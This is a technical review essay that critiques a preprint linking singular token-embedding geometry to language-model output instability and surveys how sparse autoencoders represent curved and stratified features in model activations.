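Robinson and colleagues claim that the geometry of a language model's embedding table affects the model's answers. In an earlier version of their 2025 paper, they predict that if two prompts have the same meaning and only one contains a token that their test rejects, the answer to that prompt will probably be less stable. One version of the abstract adds that the extra variability is proportional to the token's local dimension. In 2024, Robinson and colleagues had already suggested that instabilities in the training and use of language models are "unavoidable in most cases".

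The preprint never defines "stable" and uses the idea in at least four ways. Instability can mean that repeated runs of one prompt give different answers, that two paraphrases get different answers, that two models answer the same prompt differently, or that a small shift in a vector changes the output. A model can be stable in one of these senses but not another, for example by giving the same answer on every run but a different one when one word of the prompt changes.

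Robinson and colleagues cite several studies in which small changes in wording or layout led to different answers. Those studies are evidence that models can be unstable, but they don't connect the instability with irregular tokens. The preprint's support for that connection is a mathematical argument that longer prompts don't permanently remove singular points and that these points carry through to the output.

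### Whether longer prompts remove singular points

Surrounding words usually clarify an ambiguous word, so one might expect context to remove a singularity. Let $T$ be the space that the tokens sample. Listing the embeddings of a prompt's $w$ tokens in order gives a point in the product $T^w$.

Lemma 1 of the preprint states that if $X$ and $X\times Y$ are both manifolds, then $Y$ is a manifold. Robinson and colleagues apply it with $X=T^{w-1}$ and $Y=T$. If $T$ isn't a manifold, then $T^{w-1}$ and $T^w$ can't both be manifolds. At best, only every second prompt length would be free of singular points.

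The lemma is false. In 1957, the topologist R. H. Bing constructed the dogbone space by taking three-dimensional space and shrinking each of uncountably many arcs in it to a point. The result is not a manifold, but Bing proved two years later that its product with a line is ordinary four-dimensional space. If $X$ is the line and $Y$ is the dogbone space, they satisfy the lemma's conditions but not its conclusion. The error in the proof is to treat the projection from $X\times Y$ to $Y$ as a submersion. A submersion is a map between smooth manifolds, so this step already assumes that $Y$ is a manifold, which is what has to be proved.

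The conclusion about prompt lengths can also fail. A cone over the Poincaré sphere has a singular point at its tip, but a theorem Robert Edwards proved in the 1970s implies that the product of two or more such cones is a manifold. If tokens filled such a cone, the space of prompts of any given length of two or more tokens would have no singular points.

Nobody has proposed such an exotic shape for tokens, and a simpler argument proves the conclusion when $T$ is the disk with a wire attached. $T^w$ has dimension $w$ near a prompt whose $w$ tokens all lie on the wire, but dimension $w+1$ near a prompt with one token inside the disk and the rest on the wire. $T^w$ is connected because $T$ is, and a connected manifold has the same dimension everywhere, so $T^w$ is not a manifold for any $w$. This is a stronger result than the lemma was meant to prove.

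This argument works whenever the local dimension varies within one connected piece. If the disk and the wire don't touch, $T^w$ consists of separate manifolds of different dimensions and has no singular points. The results from the four models don't rule this out.

The three-page book has dimension 2 everywhere, but its local homology in degree 2 has rank 2 at a spine point and rank 1 at an ordinary point. These ranks multiply when we take products, so a prompt of $w$ tokens, with $k$ on the spine and the rest at ordinary points, has rank $2^k$ in degree $2w$. If at least one token is on the spine, the rank stays above 1 however many ordinary tokens we add.

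So the first step holds for the shapes that people usually propose, though not for the reason given. It also covers less than the word "context" suggests because, according to the preprint, $T^w$ contains the tokens' separate embeddings, before any attention step has combined them. The argument therefore provides no evidence about whether a model's layers give "mole" clearly different hidden states in a text about skin and a text about spies.

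### Whether singular points reach the output

Theorem 2 of the preprint assumes that $T$ lies inside a smooth manifold $Z$ of dimension $d$, called the bounding manifold. The model has $\ell$ coordinates per token and reads $w$ tokens, and an observer records $m$ tokens of its response. If

$$m>\frac{2wd}{\ell}\qquad\text{and}\qquad m\le w,$$

then a generic set of transformers gives a topological embedding of $T^w$ into the output. A topological embedding is a continuous one-to-one map whose inverse is also continuous, so the image has the same topology as the original, including any singular points.

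The first condition ensures that the output has enough dimensions for the space of prompts to fit in it without crossing itself. Two curves in a plane can cross in a way that no slight shift removes, but in three dimensions a slight shift separates them. In general, a slight shift can keep a shape of dimension $D$ from crossing itself if the surrounding space has more than $2D$ dimensions. The prompts lie in a space of dimension $wd$ and the output has $m\ell$ numbers, so the requirement is $m\ell>2wd$.

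For GPT-2, with 768 coordinates, a limit of 1,024 tokens and a median dimension of 14 at larger radii, the threshold is

$$\frac{2\times1{,}024\times14}{768}\approx37.3,$$

so 38 output tokens are enough. With the median at small radii, 389, the threshold is about 1,037.3. The observer would need 1,038 tokens, which is more than the context length, so the theorem doesn't apply. Llemma 7B also meets the conditions only at larger radii, while Mistral 7B and Pythia-6.9B meet them at both.

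A suitable $m$ exists exactly when $2d<\ell$, regardless of the context length, because $m$ can be as large as $w$. GPT-2 narrowly fails this condition at small radii, where $d$ is 389 and $2d=778$ is slightly more than $\ell$.

Using the median for $d$ is also a mistake, because the bounding manifold has to contain all of $T$, so $d$ must be at least the highest local dimension. Even GPT-2's upper quartiles raise the requirement to 86 tokens at larger radii and 1,417 at small ones. Singular points can make $d$ higher still. If ten lines in independent directions meet at a point, any smooth manifold that contains them has dimension at least 10, although each line has dimension 1. But short vectors probably inflate the small-radius figure. With the median of 41 that Quemy found after trimming, 110 tokens would be enough.

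A more serious difficulty is that the theorem assumes the transformer's output vector goes straight back in as the next input. A language model instead picks one token from its vocabulary and feeds in that token's embedding. If it always picks the token with the highest score, the text stays the same as the input vector moves and changes abruptly when another token's score becomes the highest. In that case, the map from vectors to text is neither continuous nor one-to-one.

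### Why an embedding doesn't imply instability

Even if the theorem applies, it doesn't show that singular tokens make the output unstable. A topological embedding is continuous, so we can keep the change in output as small as we like by making the change in input small enough. Instability requires the model to magnify small changes by a large factor. Multiplying all coordinates by 1,000 and dividing them by 1,000 are both topological embeddings that preserve the singular point where two lines cross, but only multiplying magnifies differences. The two maps rescale differences in the same way on a flat sheet, which has no singular points.

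How strongly a transformer magnifies changes near a token depends on the transformer's weights. The transformer can process any vector in the embedding space, whether or not that vector lies in $T$, and its response near "monitor" doesn't depend directly on how the other tokens are arranged. Training could create an indirect connection, for example if a model has to react sharply to small differences to distinguish tokens that are crowded together. But measurements would be needed to establish such a connection, and tokens can be crowded together on a manifold too.

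The preprint also argues that high curvature makes interpolation unstable and that distances along the token surface can be unreliable. Both are problems for an analyst who fits a surface to the tokens, but a model doesn't need to fit one. Robinson and colleagues also suggest that small perturbations could destabilize the inner products that turn a model's final vector into token scores. If the final vector changes by $\delta$ and a token's output vector is $u$, that token's score changes by at most $\|\delta\|\,\|u\|$, whatever the shape of the token space. A small change can still reverse the order of two tokens with nearly equal scores, but scores can be nearly equal without singular points.

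Another problem is that real prompts can contain only tokens from the model's vocabulary. Whether a point is singular depends on the points arbitrarily close to it, and a user can't enter any of those. The smallest change a user can make to a prompt is to add, remove or replace one token, and a paraphrase often changes several. Every one-to-one map on a finite set of prompts is a topological embedding, so for real prompts Theorem 2 implies only that different prompts give different outputs. Nikolaou and colleagues proved a similar result for last-token hidden states without assuming anything about the shape of the token space.

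### What "generic" covers

Theorem 2 relies on a theorem in *Probing the topology of the space of tokens with structured prompts*, which considers all smooth functions that could serve as the transformer. "Generic" means that the result holds on a residual subset of these functions, which is the intersection of countably many open and dense sets. This subset depends on what one chooses to measure about the output.

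It is unclear whether trained models belong to this subset. Transformers with a given architecture are a small family within the space of all smooth functions, and such a family can consist entirely of exceptions. For example, a generic smooth curve in three dimensions doesn't cross itself, but every curve of the form $(ax^2,bx^2,cx^2)$ sends $x$ and $-x$ to the same point. A residual set can also have probability zero, so "generic" doesn't mean "almost certain". The theorem of Nikolaou and colleagues avoids both problems because it concerns the parameters of actual transformers.

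The original theorem fixes every token of the prompt except the last, while Theorem 2 lets all $w$ tokens vary. The preprint describes this extension as easy but doesn't work it out.

### Recovering Llemma's dimensions from its answers

The same paper on structured prompts reports the most relevant experiment, which tested whether a model's responses contain enough information to recover the local dimensions of its tokens. For each of Llemma 7B's 32,016 tokens, the procedure had four steps:

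1. Clear the context and enter a prompt that consists of a fixed beginning and the token.
2. Let the model generate 30 tokens.
3. Repeat this to estimate the three highest token probabilities at each of the 30 positions, ignoring which tokens they belong to.
4. Use the resulting 90 probabilities as the token's new coordinates.

The researchers then used the volume-growth method of the 2024 study to estimate the local dimension around each token from these coordinates. They assumed a bounding manifold of at most 28 dimensions, so the theorem required more than 56 coordinates. Collecting the responses took 13 hours on a laptop.

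They also tried two more computationally intensive ways of measuring the output. One recorded probabilities for the whole vocabulary, combined over the 30 positions, and the other recorded them for the first position only. To compare all three measurements with the original embeddings, they drew 100 tokens at random from the vocabulary and another 100 from the tokens with a local dimension below 5.

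All three methods reproduced the difference between the two samples, though the estimates were biased and varied more than those from the embeddings. Across the whole vocabulary, the recovered dimensions were close to the embedding table's dimensions at larger radii but far below them at small radii. Tokens with very few neighbors also had lower recovered dimensions than the rest, but their estimates shifted toward the overall median of about 10.

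This is reasonable evidence that something about the embedding table carries through to the responses. It is weaker evidence for the theorem, because the researchers checked only whether dimension was preserved, and only by comparing plots. Two histograms can match even if the values for individual tokens don't, so the separation of the low-dimensional sample is more informative. That separation may have a simpler explanation, though. Robinson and colleagues report that Llemma's tokens with unusually low small-radius dimension often contain whitespace or non-printing characters. If many of the sampled tokens were like this, the model may just have responded to them similarly.

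The experiment doesn't support the instability claim either, because it didn't compare the stability of responses to regular and irregular tokens. The paper concludes that tokens near each other get similar responses, which is closer to a claim of stability.

### The missing comparison

No one appears to have published a comparison of how much output varies for rejected tokens and for otherwise similar ones. Robinson and colleagues leave the effect of irregular tokens on response variability to future experiments.

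A first check for instability might not need new model runs. The structured-prompt experiment repeatedly queried Llemma with every token in its vocabulary, including the 33 that the later test rejected. If the researchers kept the probabilities, they could check whether responses to those 33 tokens vary more than responses to similar tokens. This check would cover only one meaning of stability and only very short prompts.

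A fuller experiment would match each rejected token with several others that have about the same training frequency, vector length and number of close neighbors, and that are also whole words or fragments. It would exclude under-trained tokens, which can cause strange output for other reasons. Each group would appear in the same sentence frames, with three measurements:

- For repeated runs, the entropy of the next-token probabilities, which is high when many continuations are likely.
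- For paraphrases, the difference between the next-token probabilities after two prompts with the same meaning, one with the rejected token and one without. Pairs built around the matched tokens provide the baseline.
- For small shifts, the change in those probabilities after adding slight noise to the token's vector, divided by the size of the noise.

The last measurement is closest to the mathematical argument because it estimates how much the model magnifies a small change. If only the entropy differs, the rejected tokens may just be words after which the next token is harder to predict.

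Comparing Llemma with Mistral is an even better control because their vocabularies are nearly identical but their lists of rejected tokens differ. For example, "monitor" is on Mistral's list but not Llemma's. If irregularity causes instability, the gap between "monitor" and its matched tokens should be larger in Mistral. Ambiguity alone couldn't explain such a difference, because the word has the same meanings in both models.

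The experiment needs many tokens, since most of the rejections may be false positives. Suppose it uses all 195 rejections from the four models, with five matched tokens for each, and only 30 of the rejected tokens are truly irregular. The experiment would have an 80 percent chance of a significant result only if the variability of those 30 were at least about 1.4 standard deviations above that of the matched tokens. A null result would therefore not rule out a smaller effect.

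### A proposed repair

Zhao (2025), in *TokenBlowUp*, accepted that singular tokens cause instability and proposed a way to remove the singularities. The method uses the blow-up, a construction from algebraic geometry that replaces a point with the set of all directions through it. If two lines cross at that point, for example, they pass through separate points after the blow-up. Zhao suggested that the meanings of an ambiguous token correspond to different directions, and that a small neural network could choose among them based on the surrounding words.

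The paper offers definitions, a theorem and an outline of a new architecture, but it does not train a model or measure output stability. Its definition of a singular token is also too broad, because it includes any token whose estimated dimension changes by more than a chosen amount between two radii. The estimate is the slope of the number of tokens in a ball against the ball's radius, both on log scales. In a finite table, that number jumps whenever the ball reaches another token. If it rises from 1 to 2 while the radius grows by 1 percent, the slope is about 70, and the slope is 0 where no token enters. With small enough steps, every token with a neighbor in range is singular.

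A single blow-up also does not always remove a singular point. The line $y=0$ and the parabola $y=x^2$ are tangent at the origin, so they still meet after one blow-up. Zhao withdrew the paper in October 2025.

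## Using sparse autoencoders and linear features on stratified data

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) reconstructs each hidden state as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. SAEs rely on the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that a model represents each concept as one direction and adds up the directions of the concepts present. Sums of a few directions themselves form a stratified space, so an SAE's suitability for stratified data depends on whether the pieces of that space match those of the data.

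### The encoder, the decoder and their cones

Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Projecting Assumptions*, give the standard formulas. For a hidden state $x$, an SAE computes

$$z=g(W^{\mathsf T}x+b_e),\qquad \hat x=Dz+b_d.$$

The encoder on the left produces one coefficient for each direction in the dictionary. The decoder on the right multiplies each direction, a column of $D$, by its coefficient and adds up the results. Training minimizes the squared error $\|x-\hat x\|^2$, usually with a penalty that keeps most coefficients at zero.

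The function $g$ determines which features (directions with their coefficients) are active. ReLU sets negative values to zero, and training penalizes the sum of the coefficients. JumpReLU also sets small positive values to zero, and its penalty counts the active features. TopK keeps only the $k$ largest values, so it needs no penalty.

The coefficients are nonnegative, so if $m$ features are active and their directions are linearly independent, the possible sums fill a flat cone of dimension $m$ with its tip at $b_d$. Each set of active features has its own cone, and two cones meet where the coefficients of the features they don't share are zero. Every reconstruction lies in the union of these cones.

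### A linear dictionary with varying dimension

Suppose a dictionary has four independent directions, and at most two features are active at once. Each of the six possible pairs fills a flat sheet. Each direction belongs to three pairs, so three sheets meet along it, as the pages do along the spine of the three-page book.

A fifth independent direction whose feature is active only when the other four are off would add a one-dimensional ray that touches the sheets only at the tip. The strata would then be the tip, five rays and six sheets.

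| Place | Active features | Local dimension | Local homology rank in degree 1 | Rank in degree 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inside a sheet | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| On one of the first four rays | 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| On the fifth ray | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| At the tip | 0 | 2 on the sheets, 1 on the fifth ray | 1 | 3 |

This space isn't a manifold, although every point in it is a sum of at most two features. With enough data, the slope-change test of Robinson and colleagues would reject both null hypotheses at points on the fifth ray near the tip, as it would on the wire attached to a disk. Varying local dimension and singular points therefore don't rule out linear features.

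Real dictionaries have more directions than the hidden state has coordinates, so the directions can't all be linearly independent. But if every set of $2k$ directions is linearly independent, two different sets of at most $k$ active features still never produce the same point, and the cones meet only where they share features. With 4,096 coordinates, this condition can hold for any $k$ up to 2,048.

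### When the number of active features equals the local dimension

The number of active features equals the local dimension of the reconstructions if the active directions are independent, their coefficients vary freely, and the point is far enough from the edges of its cone that its neighbors have the same active features. On the first four rays in the example, the last condition fails, and only one feature is active although the local dimension is 2.

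The number of active features overestimates the dimension when their coefficients don't vary freely. A feature that is always either off or at full strength adds no dimension, and two features that always appear in the same ratio together add only one. A TopK autoencoder fixes the number of active features in advance.

The count can also be too low, because a sparsity rule can discard variation that is spread thinly over many directions. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) uses a simple model of this case, in which a hidden state consists of one stable direction plus random variation in $k-1$ others. If the stable part has length 1 and the random part has a typical length of 1 spread over 100 directions, each random coefficient is about 0.1. An encoder that zeroes everything below 0.3 would keep the stable feature and discard more than 99 percent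 of the random coefficients, so the count would be close to 1 where the local dimension is 100.

A mismatch between the number of active SAE features and the estimated local dimension is weak evidence about the data. An SAE may have 64 active features where an estimator gives a local dimension of 10, either because many coefficients vary together or because the estimate is too low.

### Circular features

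Curved features are a more serious problem than varying dimension. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) defines a multidimensional feature as irreducible if no rotation and shift splits it either into statistically independent parts or into parts that never occur together, one of which has lower dimension. The fifth ray and the sheets in the example would split in the second way, but a circle does not split in either way.

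To find irreducible features, Engels and colleagues grouped an SAE's directions by cosine similarity. They then rebuilt the hidden states from one group at a time and scored the resulting point clouds. Among 1,000 groups in GPT-2, the days of the week ranked 9th, the months 28th and the years of the twentieth century 15th. In plots of these three groups, the days, months and years each appeared in order around a circle.

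Engels and colleagues also tested whether models use such circles, with questions such as which day is two days from Monday. Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 weekday questions and 125 of 144 month questions correctly. In Mistral's early layers, they moved the position on the circle to another day or month and set the rest of the token's hidden state to its average over all the questions. This shifted the answer almost as much as replacing the whole hidden state with one from a question about that other day or month. GPT-2 also has the circles but answered only 8 of the weekday questions and 10 of the month questions correctly, so finding a circle doesn't show that a model can calculate with it.

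The SAE's directions were useful for these interventions. Engels and colleagues measured the score of the original answer minus the score of the substituted one, so a more negative value means a stronger effect. In layer 8 of Mistral, the plane found by the SAE gave −2.01, and a plane fitted directly to labeled examples gave −2.58. When they applied both planes to layer 6, the SAE's plane gave −2.32 and the fitted plane gave 0.03.

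### How directions accumulate on a curve

If only one feature can be active at a time, a sparse autoencoder needs many directions to reconstruct a circle of radius 1 accurately. With $n$ evenly spaced directions, the mean squared error is about $\pi^2/(3n^2)$, which is 0.05 for 8 directions and 0.006 for 24. If two features can be active, four directions spaced at right angles reconstruct the circle exactly.

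Even then, more directions lower the ReLU penalty slightly. With four directions, the coefficients of a point on the circle add up to 1.27 on average. With many directions, each point lies almost exactly along one of them, and the sum approaches 1. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (Michaud, Gorton and McGrath, 2025) reports this effect in training, where SAEs covered a circle with dozens of directions before the loss stopped falling.

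They worried that common curved features could take up directions that would otherwise represent rarer concepts. In their model, the $i$-th most common feature appears with a frequency proportional to $i^{-(1+\alpha)}$, and the loss on a feature with $n$ directions falls as $n^{-\beta}$. The number of features that get at least one of the SAE's $N$ directions then grows as

$$D(N)\propto\begin{cases}N & \text{if }\alpha<\beta,\\[2pt] N^{(1+\beta)/(1+\alpha)} & \text{if }\beta<\alpha.\end{cases}$$

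For example, with $\alpha=0.5$ and $\beta=0.05$, a dictionary 100 times larger would represent only 25 times as many features. In one simulation by Michaud and colleagues, only the most common feature was curved, yet an SAE with 100 million directions represented just 3 million features.

It is unclear whether real SAEs behave this way. Michaud and colleagues measured a $\beta$ of about 0.05 on spheres of 6 to 8 dimensions. But when the points also varied in distance from the center, the loss stopped improving at about two directions per dimension. The shape of the encoder probably explains the difference. A ReLU feature that is active within 22.5 degrees of its direction at radius 1 is active within 62 degrees at radius 2 and is never active at radius 0.5, so it can't cover the same arc at every radius. This explanation wouldn't apply to a TopK encoder without biases, because rescaling a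 hidden state doesn't change which features are largest. Michaud and colleagues used only ReLU and JumpReLU in their experiments on synthetic manifolds.

The radius of circular features appears to vary in real models. Engels and colleagues describe their circular features as cones, because the first principal component measures intensity and determines the radius.

The estimate of $\alpha$ seems to contain a mistake. Michaud and colleagues plotted how often each feature was active against its rank on logarithmic axes, using two SAEs for Google's Gemma models, and found slopes of −0.57 and −0.74. They infer that $\alpha$ is about 0.5 to 0.7. But in their formula the slope is $-(1+\alpha)$, so $\alpha$ should be between −0.43 and −0.26, which would put these SAEs in the harmless regime. The corrected figure is also doubtful, because an SAE's features may differ in frequency from the concepts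 in the model.

Comparing feature directions is a more direct check for heavy accumulation, which should produce many nearly identical directions. In the Gemma SAEs with any excess of near-duplicates, only 10 to 100 features had a nearest neighbor with a cosine similarity above 0.97. In the SAE that Michaud and colleagues examined further, those neighbors never activated across more than 250 million tokens.

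### A curve that counts characters

The clearest example in a large language model comes from *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026; first published in October 2025), which studies how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts line breaks in fixed-width text. To do this, the model has to track how many characters the current line contains.

Gurnee and colleagues used a crosscoder with 10 million features. A crosscoder is a relative of the SAE that covers several layers at once. Ten of the features respond to the character count, each over its own range. One is active from about 35 to 55 characters, and another from 45 to 65. The researchers also averaged the hidden states for each count from 1 to 150. These averages form a twisting curve, and six principal components capture 95 percent of its variance. Changing the hidden states only within those six dimensions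 changed where the model broke the line.

The curve has dimension 1 and needs about six coordinates, but only two or three of the ten features are active at any point, so we can't use any of these numbers in place of another.

The cones explain how so few features can follow the curve. If only neighboring pairs are active, the ten directions form nine flat sheets in a row, like a folded fan. The sheets meet at creases even where the curve is smooth, and Gurnee and colleagues found mild kinks near the feature directions. Each crease joins only two sheets, so it isn't a singular point, but a test for sharp corners could mistake it for a property of the model. Tests for singular points should therefore use the original hidden states, not the reconstructions.

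### Whether SAEs recover whole manifolds

*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three ways a sparse autoencoder can represent a concept manifold. In compact capture, a small fixed group of directions represents the whole manifold. In shattering, separate directions cover separate regions. In dilution, the sets of active directions overlap, but no small group represents the whole manifold.

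They first trained TopK SAEs on artificial data with 48 known manifolds in 128 dimensions. The SAEs captured the manifolds best with about four active features. The manifolds shattered with fewer and became diluted with more.

They then trained five types of SAE on layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B, with 64 to 256 active features, and analyzed only those that explained more than 85 percent of the variance. None achieved compact capture. As they added features, the explained variance leveled off only well beyond the number of coordinates that each manifold occupies. (Some excess is unavoidable. Non-negative sums of two directions can't reach all the way around a circle centered on the tip, which takes at least three.)

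Most of the SAEs represented calendar years with some features for the final digit, each active once every ten years, and others for the decade. A single feature therefore reveals little about the shape of the whole manifold. Bhalla and colleagues also found that grouping features by the cosine similarity of their directions failed to identify which ones belonged to the same manifold, while grouping them by which were active together worked much better. This may explain why Engels and colleagues found so few multidimensional features.

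But shattering isn't always a failure. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, tested whether the space between weekdays on the circle has any meaning in Llama-3.1-8B. Neighboring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart, but adding a time of day moved the hidden state by at most 6.3 degrees, and phrases unrelated to time moved it by similar amounts. Steering halfway toward the next day changed the model's predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours, while a shift of the same size off the circle changed it by one to two hours.

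When a prompt expressed uncertainty between two days, the hidden state moved inward along one day's spoke instead of around the ring. Seven directions with variable strength would represent that pattern well, so an SAE with one feature per weekday may have found the right structure. Gupta and colleagues studied only one concept, which takes discrete values, so their result may not extend to colors or character counts.

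### One sparsity level for every region

Hindupur and colleagues show that each encoder suits concepts arranged in a particular way. They also designed an encoder, SpaDE, which compares a hidden state with learned prototypes.

| Encoder | Where a feature is active | Arrangement of concepts that suits it | Number of active features can vary |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU, JumpReLU | On one side of a flat boundary | A flat boundary separates each concept from the rest | Yes |
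| TopK | In a set of pyramid-shaped regions | Concepts differ in angle and have equal dimension | No |
| SpaDE | Near a prototype | Concepts are separated by distance | Yes |

SpaDE's coefficients add up to 1, so reconstructions with $m$ active features fill a piece of dimension $m-1$ (a segment, a triangle and so on) instead of a cone.

To test the effect of dimension, Hindupur and colleagues generated five clusters with similar total variance and dimensions of 6, 14, 30, 62 and 126 in a 128-dimensional space. With TopK, the error for a cluster fell below 20 percent of its variance only once $k$ exceeded the cluster's dimension. The other encoders adjusted the number of active features, and their error stayed below 20 percent for nearly all clusters.

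In principle, $k$ doesn't have to exceed the cluster's dimension. In a Gaussian cluster, the largest 32 percent of the coordinates hold 80 percent of the variance, so an ideal dictionary would need only about 40 active features to capture that much of the variance in the cluster of dimension 126. The trained SAEs evidently didn't learn such a dictionary, or had too few directions for it.

In a second experiment, the clusters lay in a plane at different distances from the origin. ReLU and JumpReLU features identified a cluster perfectly if a straight line could separate it from the others. For a cluster closer to the origin, the F1 score of these features, which combines precision and recall, never exceeded 0.5. SpaDE scored 1 on both kinds of cluster. A low-dimensional stratum surrounded by others could cause the same difficulty, but that is an inference from artificial clusters.

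Hindupur and colleagues don't claim that SpaDE is the best choice in general. They tested it on mutually exclusive concepts, whereas a hidden state usually combines several concepts. They also warn that SpaDE's features can become too specialized.

### Splitting and absorption where pieces meet

Feature splitting occurs when a larger dictionary divides one feature into several narrower ones. Gurnee and colleagues saw some splitting in the counting features, which split by line width. Splitting subdivides a cone and adds edges inside it, so an edge between two features may not correspond to anything in the data.

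In feature absorption, a specific feature takes over part of a general one. Suppose $u$ is the direction for punctuation and $v$, perpendicular to $u$, is the extra direction for question marks. Question marks fill a sheet, and ordinary punctuation lies along the edge of that sheet in the direction $u$. The coefficients of a point $u+bv$ add up to $1+b$.

The SAE can lower this sum by replacing $v$ with the combined direction $w=(u+v)/\sqrt2$. For $b$ up to 1,

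$$u+bv=(1-b)\,u+\sqrt2\,b\,w,$$

and the coefficients add up to only $1+0.41b$. But the punctuation coefficient now falls from 1 to 0 as $b$ rises from 0 to 1, although every point contains the same amount of $u$. Anyone who reads the coefficients would conclude that punctuation disappears just where the two pieces meet.

This calculation shows that the penalty can favor absorption at a boundary, but it doesn't show that absorption happens at any particular boundary in a language model. Michaud and colleagues note that absorption violates their model's assumptions, which require each direction to belong to one feature.

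### Alternatives to a single list of directions

A mixture of factor analyzers divides the space into regions, each with its own center and a few directions of variation. *From Directions to Regions* (2026) applies this model to language model activations, and *MAxBench* (2026) includes one with 9,000 regions in a benchmark for locating concepts. Each region is flat, but many regions together can follow a curve.

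The drawback of using regions is that they can't be added together, as dictionary directions can. Suppose a hidden state combines three independent concepts with ten values each. A dictionary can represent every combination with 30 directions, but a model with a separate region for each combination needs 1,000.

Block-sparse featurizers keep the sum but replace single directions with small groups. *Structuring Sparsity* (2026) introduced them for image models, and *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers* (2026) gives the underlying model as

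$$x=\sum_{g\in S}z_gD_g+\varepsilon,$$

where each $D_g$ is a block of $b$ perpendicular directions and only a few blocks are active. The encoder selects whole blocks by the length of $z_g$, so all the directions for a color circle can switch on together. In theory, this should reduce the need to cover a curve with many separate features. With equal block sizes and a fixed number of active blocks, however, the method still allots the same number of coordinates to every hidden state. A newer variant for images, *Guided Group Featurizers (GGF)* (2026), uses objects to guide the training.

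Other methods let the number of active features vary. *AdaptiveK* (2025) sets $k$ based on an estimate of how complex a text is, while *SoftSAE* (2026) learns the number during training, which takes more compute. Neither bases the number on local dimension, so they would suit stratified data only if complex inputs also have higher local dimension. This is plausible because Viswanathan and colleagues found higher estimated dimension for prompts that a model predicted less well.

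*Sparse Autoencoders, Again?* (2025) combines an SAE with a variational autoencoder, a related network whose encoder is partly random. The paper proves that the best possible solutions recover certain data on a union of manifolds, but training may not reach them. For a concept that is already known, *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (2026) offers a supervised method that uses hidden states labeled with the concept's values. The method assumes that these values are independent of everything else in the hidden state.

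### Whether to keep linear dictionaries

The best argument for keeping SAEs is that they find structure nobody specified in advance and represent combinations efficiently. Gurnee and colleagues discovered the counting curve by noticing its features, and Engels and colleagues found planes that worked across layers. Despite their results, Bhalla and colleagues don't think the mismatch is a reason to reject SAEs. An SAE that reconstructs hidden states well must preserve their geometry, even if it spreads a manifold over many features, and those features can be grouped afterward.

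The argument for replacing sparse autoencoders (SAEs) is that grouping their features is unreliable and the fragments are hard to interpret. Gurnee and colleagues call the extra pieces a "complexity tax". Bhalla and colleagues argue that steering with one feature can push a hidden state off a curved manifold, which would explain why it often works poorly. They also suggest that SAEs trained from different random starting points can divide the same manifold differently, so a list of features may partly depend on the starting point.

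The evidence favors using a linear dictionary to search for structure and a group or local model to describe any curved structure it finds. Varying dimension alone doesn't justify switching from a linear dictionary, though it is a reason to avoid a fixed $k$. This evidence concerns only curvature and unequal dimension, and none of these studies compared methods at a confirmed singular point in a language model.

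### Checks for a particular SAE

The first check is whether the SAE works equally well at every local dimension. An analyst can estimate the local dimension around each hidden state, using each word only once, and divide the states into four groups by dimension. For each group, the analyst calculates the reconstruction error as a share of the group's variance, and the average number of active features. A TopK SAE fixes the number of active features, so only the error can vary. If the error rises with dimension, the analyst should retrain with a larger $k$ to see whether the gap closes. The groups also need similar word frequencies, because rare words may have larger errors for other reasons. Hindupur and colleagues measured this relationship for clusters of known dimension, so using estimated dimensions extends their method.

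Near a suspected boundary, the analyst can compare pairs of hidden states on opposite sides with pairs equally far apart within one part. If the active features change more across the boundary, this suggests that the SAE represents it. If a general feature switches off while its concept is still present, this suggests absorption. The analyst can then repeat the comparison using SAEs trained from different random seeds and with different dictionary sizes. If the change appears in a different place each time, it probably comes from the dictionary.

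An analyst can compare an SAE with a local linear model on the 200 nearest neighbors of a hidden state. The local model uses the first ten principal components of 150 of those neighbors, and the SAE uses the ten features that best explain the same 150. The analyst then measures both models' errors on the other 50, after subtracting the average of the 150 from both the hidden states and the reconstructions. The local model will nearly always do somewhat better, because principal component analysis chooses the best directions for that neighborhood. Running the same test on artificial data built from the SAE's own dictionary gives a baseline for the gap. A much larger gap in the real data suggests curvature, dilution or a missing feature, but it doesn't show that strata meet there.

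A comparison across the whole space should also use models with the same number of stored values. A decoder with 32,768 directions of 4,096 coordinates stores about 134 million numbers, enough for roughly 2,980 regions with a center and ten directions each. If a model with that many regions has lower error on new text at the same number of coefficients, local structure matters more than the ability to add concepts together.
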